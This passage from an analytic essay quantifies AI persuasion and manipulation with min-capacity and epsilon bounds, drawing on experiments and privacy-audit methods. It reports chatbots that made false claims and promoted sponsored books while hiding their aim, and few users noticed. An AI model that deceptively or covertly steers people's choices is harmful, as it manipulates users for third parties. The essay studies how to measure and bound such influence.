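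The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted most of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, and that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change. Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

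A rule of truthfulness can still limit an AI's influence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that a model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when they told it to give only accurate information. Such a rule probably limits influence most where the facts are against the conclusion. It would do less to stop an adviser from steering someone toward one of two banks when both have real advantages.

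### From a difference in rates to bits

To compare these results with the bounds in earlier sections, we can write an experiment as a channel. The secret is the condition a person was in, and the output is what she did. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and "yes" has probability p in the persuaded group and a lower probability q in the other. The largest entries in the two columns are p and 1 − q, so

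min-capacity = log₂ (1 + p − q)

A shift of 10 percentage points corresponds to a min-capacity of log₂ 1.1, or 0.14 bits. An observer who initially considers the two conditions equally likely, and sees only a person's answer, can correctly guess that person's condition 55% of the time, compared with 50% without the answer.

The worst-case ratio is the larger of p/q and (1 − q)/(1 − p), and its natural logarithm is the smallest epsilon consistent with the two rates. Unlike min-capacity, this ratio depends on the rates' values as well as the difference between them.

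Salvi and colleagues ran a shopping experiment that measured how often people chose sponsored books. About 2,000 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers picked one book in five at random to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better on average than the others. In the comparison group, a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of people chose one. In the other groups, the chatbot tried to sell the sponsored books, either without any disclosure, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, or with instructions to hide what it was doing.

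In the expert contest, 48% of people who at first opposed the statement supported it after talking to the AI. Among initial opponents who talked to human persuaders, 24% to 34% did, depending on the group of persuaders.

| Comparison | Rates | Min-capacity | Condition guessed correctly | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, common outcome | 50% and 60% | 0.14 bits | 55% | 1.25 |
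| Invented example, rare outcome | 1% and 11% | 0.14 bits | 55% | 11 |
| Opponents won over: best human group and AI | 34% and 48% | 0.19 bits | 57% | 1.41 |
| Sponsored book: neutral and concealed promotion | 26.8% and 40.7% | 0.19 bits | 57% | 1.52 |
| Sponsored book: neutral and labelled promotion | 26.8% and 55.5% | 0.36 bits | 64% | 2.07 |
| Sponsored book: neutral and undisclosed promotion | 26.8% and 61.2% | 0.43 bits | 67% | 2.28 |

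Even the strongest result in this table is less than half a bit, yet the chatbot more than doubled the number of people who took the sponsor's product. Only 22% of the people who saw undisclosed promotion reported any bias, and only 15% did when the chatbot had instructions to conceal its aim.

These ratios ignore sampling error. To allow for it, we can divide the lowest plausible value of the higher rate by the highest plausible value of the lower one. For undisclosed promotion, the 95% confidence intervals are 56.4% to 65.9% and 22.5% to 31.2%, so the ratio is at least 56.4/31.2, or 1.81. The experiment therefore supports an epsilon of at least 0.59, less than the 0.83 in the previous section.

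If we know only the difference d between two rates, the smallest ratio they could have is (1 + d)/(1 − d), which occurs when the rates are equally far above and below 50%. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Compared with an unrelated video, a campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with an AI model raised it by 20.3. For the AI, this gives a min-capacity of 0.27 bits and a ratio of at least 1.203/0.797, or 1.51. The true ratio could be much larger if few people would otherwise have supported the policy.

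### Why an average rating is not enough

A 10-point shift in the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100 can reveal more about which conversation people had than a shift of 10 percentage points in a yes-or-no rate. Suppose the average rating is 45 after a neutral conversation and 55 after a persuasive one. If everyone answers either 0 or 100, the share answering 100 is 45% in the neutral group and 55% in the persuasive group, so the min-capacity is 0.14 bits and the worst-case ratio is 1.22. But if everyone in the neutral group answers exactly 45 and everyone in the persuasive group answers exactly 55, a single rating reveals which conversation the person had. The min-capacity is then 1 bit, and the worst-case ratio is infinite.

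To calculate either number, we need to know how often people in each group gave each rating, but the difference between the groups' averages sets a minimum for both. If no set of ratings differed in probability by more than d between the groups, the averages could differ by at most 100 × d points. The AI's shift of 12.9 points therefore implies that some set of ratings differed in probability by at least 12.9 percentage points, so the min-capacity is at least 0.17 bits and the ratio is at least 1.30. The shift doesn't imply a maximum below one bit for the min-capacity, or any maximum for the ratio.

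The same reasoning applies to the donations, since each person could give between 0 and 100 pence. An average increase of 21.3 pence means at least 0.28 bits.

### People whom the average leaves out

An influence bound has to hold for every user and every question, while an experiment usually reports an average. If a conversation multiplied no person's probability of making some choice by more than 1.5, it couldn't multiply the group's average by more than 1.5 either. The ratio of the averages is therefore a valid lower bound on the ratio for the person most affected, but it may be far too low. Suppose a conversation raises the rate of some choice from 10% to 50% in one-twentieth of the population and leaves everyone else at 10%. The overall rate rises to 12%, a ratio of 1.2, while the ratio in the affected group is 5. Opposite effects can also cancel, so an AI can change many people's choices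 without changing the average.

AI's effects on beliefs vary between people. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among participants who initially disagreed with the statement.

An AI may affect different people most when the outcome is an action rather than an attitude. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In their second experiment, conversations with an AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, which is a min-capacity of 0.26 bits. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly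 among people who did. The AI models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

So a small effect on attitudes doesn't show that the effect on behaviour is small. The post-processing rule doesn't apply here, because a decision to sign depends on more than the rating a person gives in a survey. It may depend on anything in the conversation, such as a suggestion to sign now instead of later.

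Results for one instruction, topic or country may not carry over to another. When Chen and colleagues told models to rely on information, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models rose slightly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with conversations about public policy, finance and health. Its results differed between topics and countries.

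An assistant's influence may also depend on how long people talk to it. The shopping experiment had one session, and a typical political conversation lasted 7 to 14 minutes. Since the effects on attitudes shrink over the following months, a single conversation may matter little by the time of an election. But an assistant that someone consults every day has many chances to renew the effect. On the other hand, the participants were paid for their time, and people who aren't paid may not stay for a long political discussion.

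### Outcomes that nobody in the sample shows

If an experiment with n randomly chosen people never produces an outcome, we can be 95% confident only that the outcome's rate in the population is below about 3/n. If the rate is r, the chance that none of the n people shows the outcome is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n.

In the shopping experiment, 404 people encountered undisclosed promotion. Even if none of them formed a particular harmful belief, it could still occur in 0.74% of people, or 740,000 out of a hundred million users. If none of the 76,977 participants in the 2025 study had formed such a belief, its rate could still be about 1 in 26,000, or some 3,900 out of a hundred million users.

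Missing such a belief hardly changes an estimate of min-capacity, but it can make an infinite epsilon look small.

The belief about the lethal mixture, which a harmful objective raised from one user in 10,000 to one in 100 (an epsilon of 4.6), shows how many participants a test would need. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns equal numbers of people to the two objectives, and the results come out as close to these rates as whole numbers allow. With 95% confidence limits, she could establish the following:

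| People in each group | Believers, harmless objective | Believers, harmful objective | Epsilon is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.4 |

With 400 people in each group, about as many as in the shopping experiment, she would have no firm evidence of any influence, even though the AI had made a dangerous belief a hundred times as common. She would also have to know which belief to ask about.

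### Lower bounds from privacy audits

Researchers who check differentially private training face the same problem. An auditor creates a distinctive record, often called a canary, and trains models both with it and without it. An attack then tries to tell from each model whether the canary was in the data. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives the resulting bound from the definition of differential privacy:

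ε ≥ ln ( (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate )

The true positive rate is how often the attack reports a canary when one was present, and the false positive rate is how often it reports one when none was. To allow for sampling error, the auditor uses a lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and an upper limit for the false positive rate. When δ = 0, this is the calculation we used for the sponsored books, with trained models in place of shoppers.

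Without confidence limits, an audit can produce absurd results. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of an attack that finds the canary once in N attempts and never raises a false alarm. Dividing by a false positive rate of zero suggests that epsilon is infinite, as long as δ is below 1/N. But two more trials could add one miss and one false alarm, making the true and false positive rates equal and leaving no evidence of a leak.

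Large values of epsilon are especially hard to demonstrate. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a high-confidence lower bound on epsilon often requires thousands or millions of observations. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), the range of values an audit can report grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. Even if an outcome occurred for everyone in one group and nobody in the other, the confidence limits would support an epsilon of at most 5.6 with 1,000 people in each group, and at most 12.5 with a million in each.

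As with the drug ads, a lower bound above a claimed epsilon is strong evidence against the claim. If the lower bound is below the claimed epsilon, the claim may be true, or the auditor may have chosen a weak attack.

An experiment can bound the average effect on an outcome that the researchers chose in advance. Based on the confidence intervals in the shopping experiment, undisclosed promotion probably made choosing a sponsored book at most 2.9 times (65.9/22.5) as common among people like the participants. The experiment didn't bound the effect on their other beliefs or the effect of a different instruction. Epsilon has to cover all of these, including outcomes nobody thought to measure.

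That requires a proof. The clinic could prove a limit for its noisy count because its programmers chose the noise and knew the probability of every value. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for how a person will respond to an argument. A proof about an AI adviser would therefore have to start from its messages, as the influence bound does.
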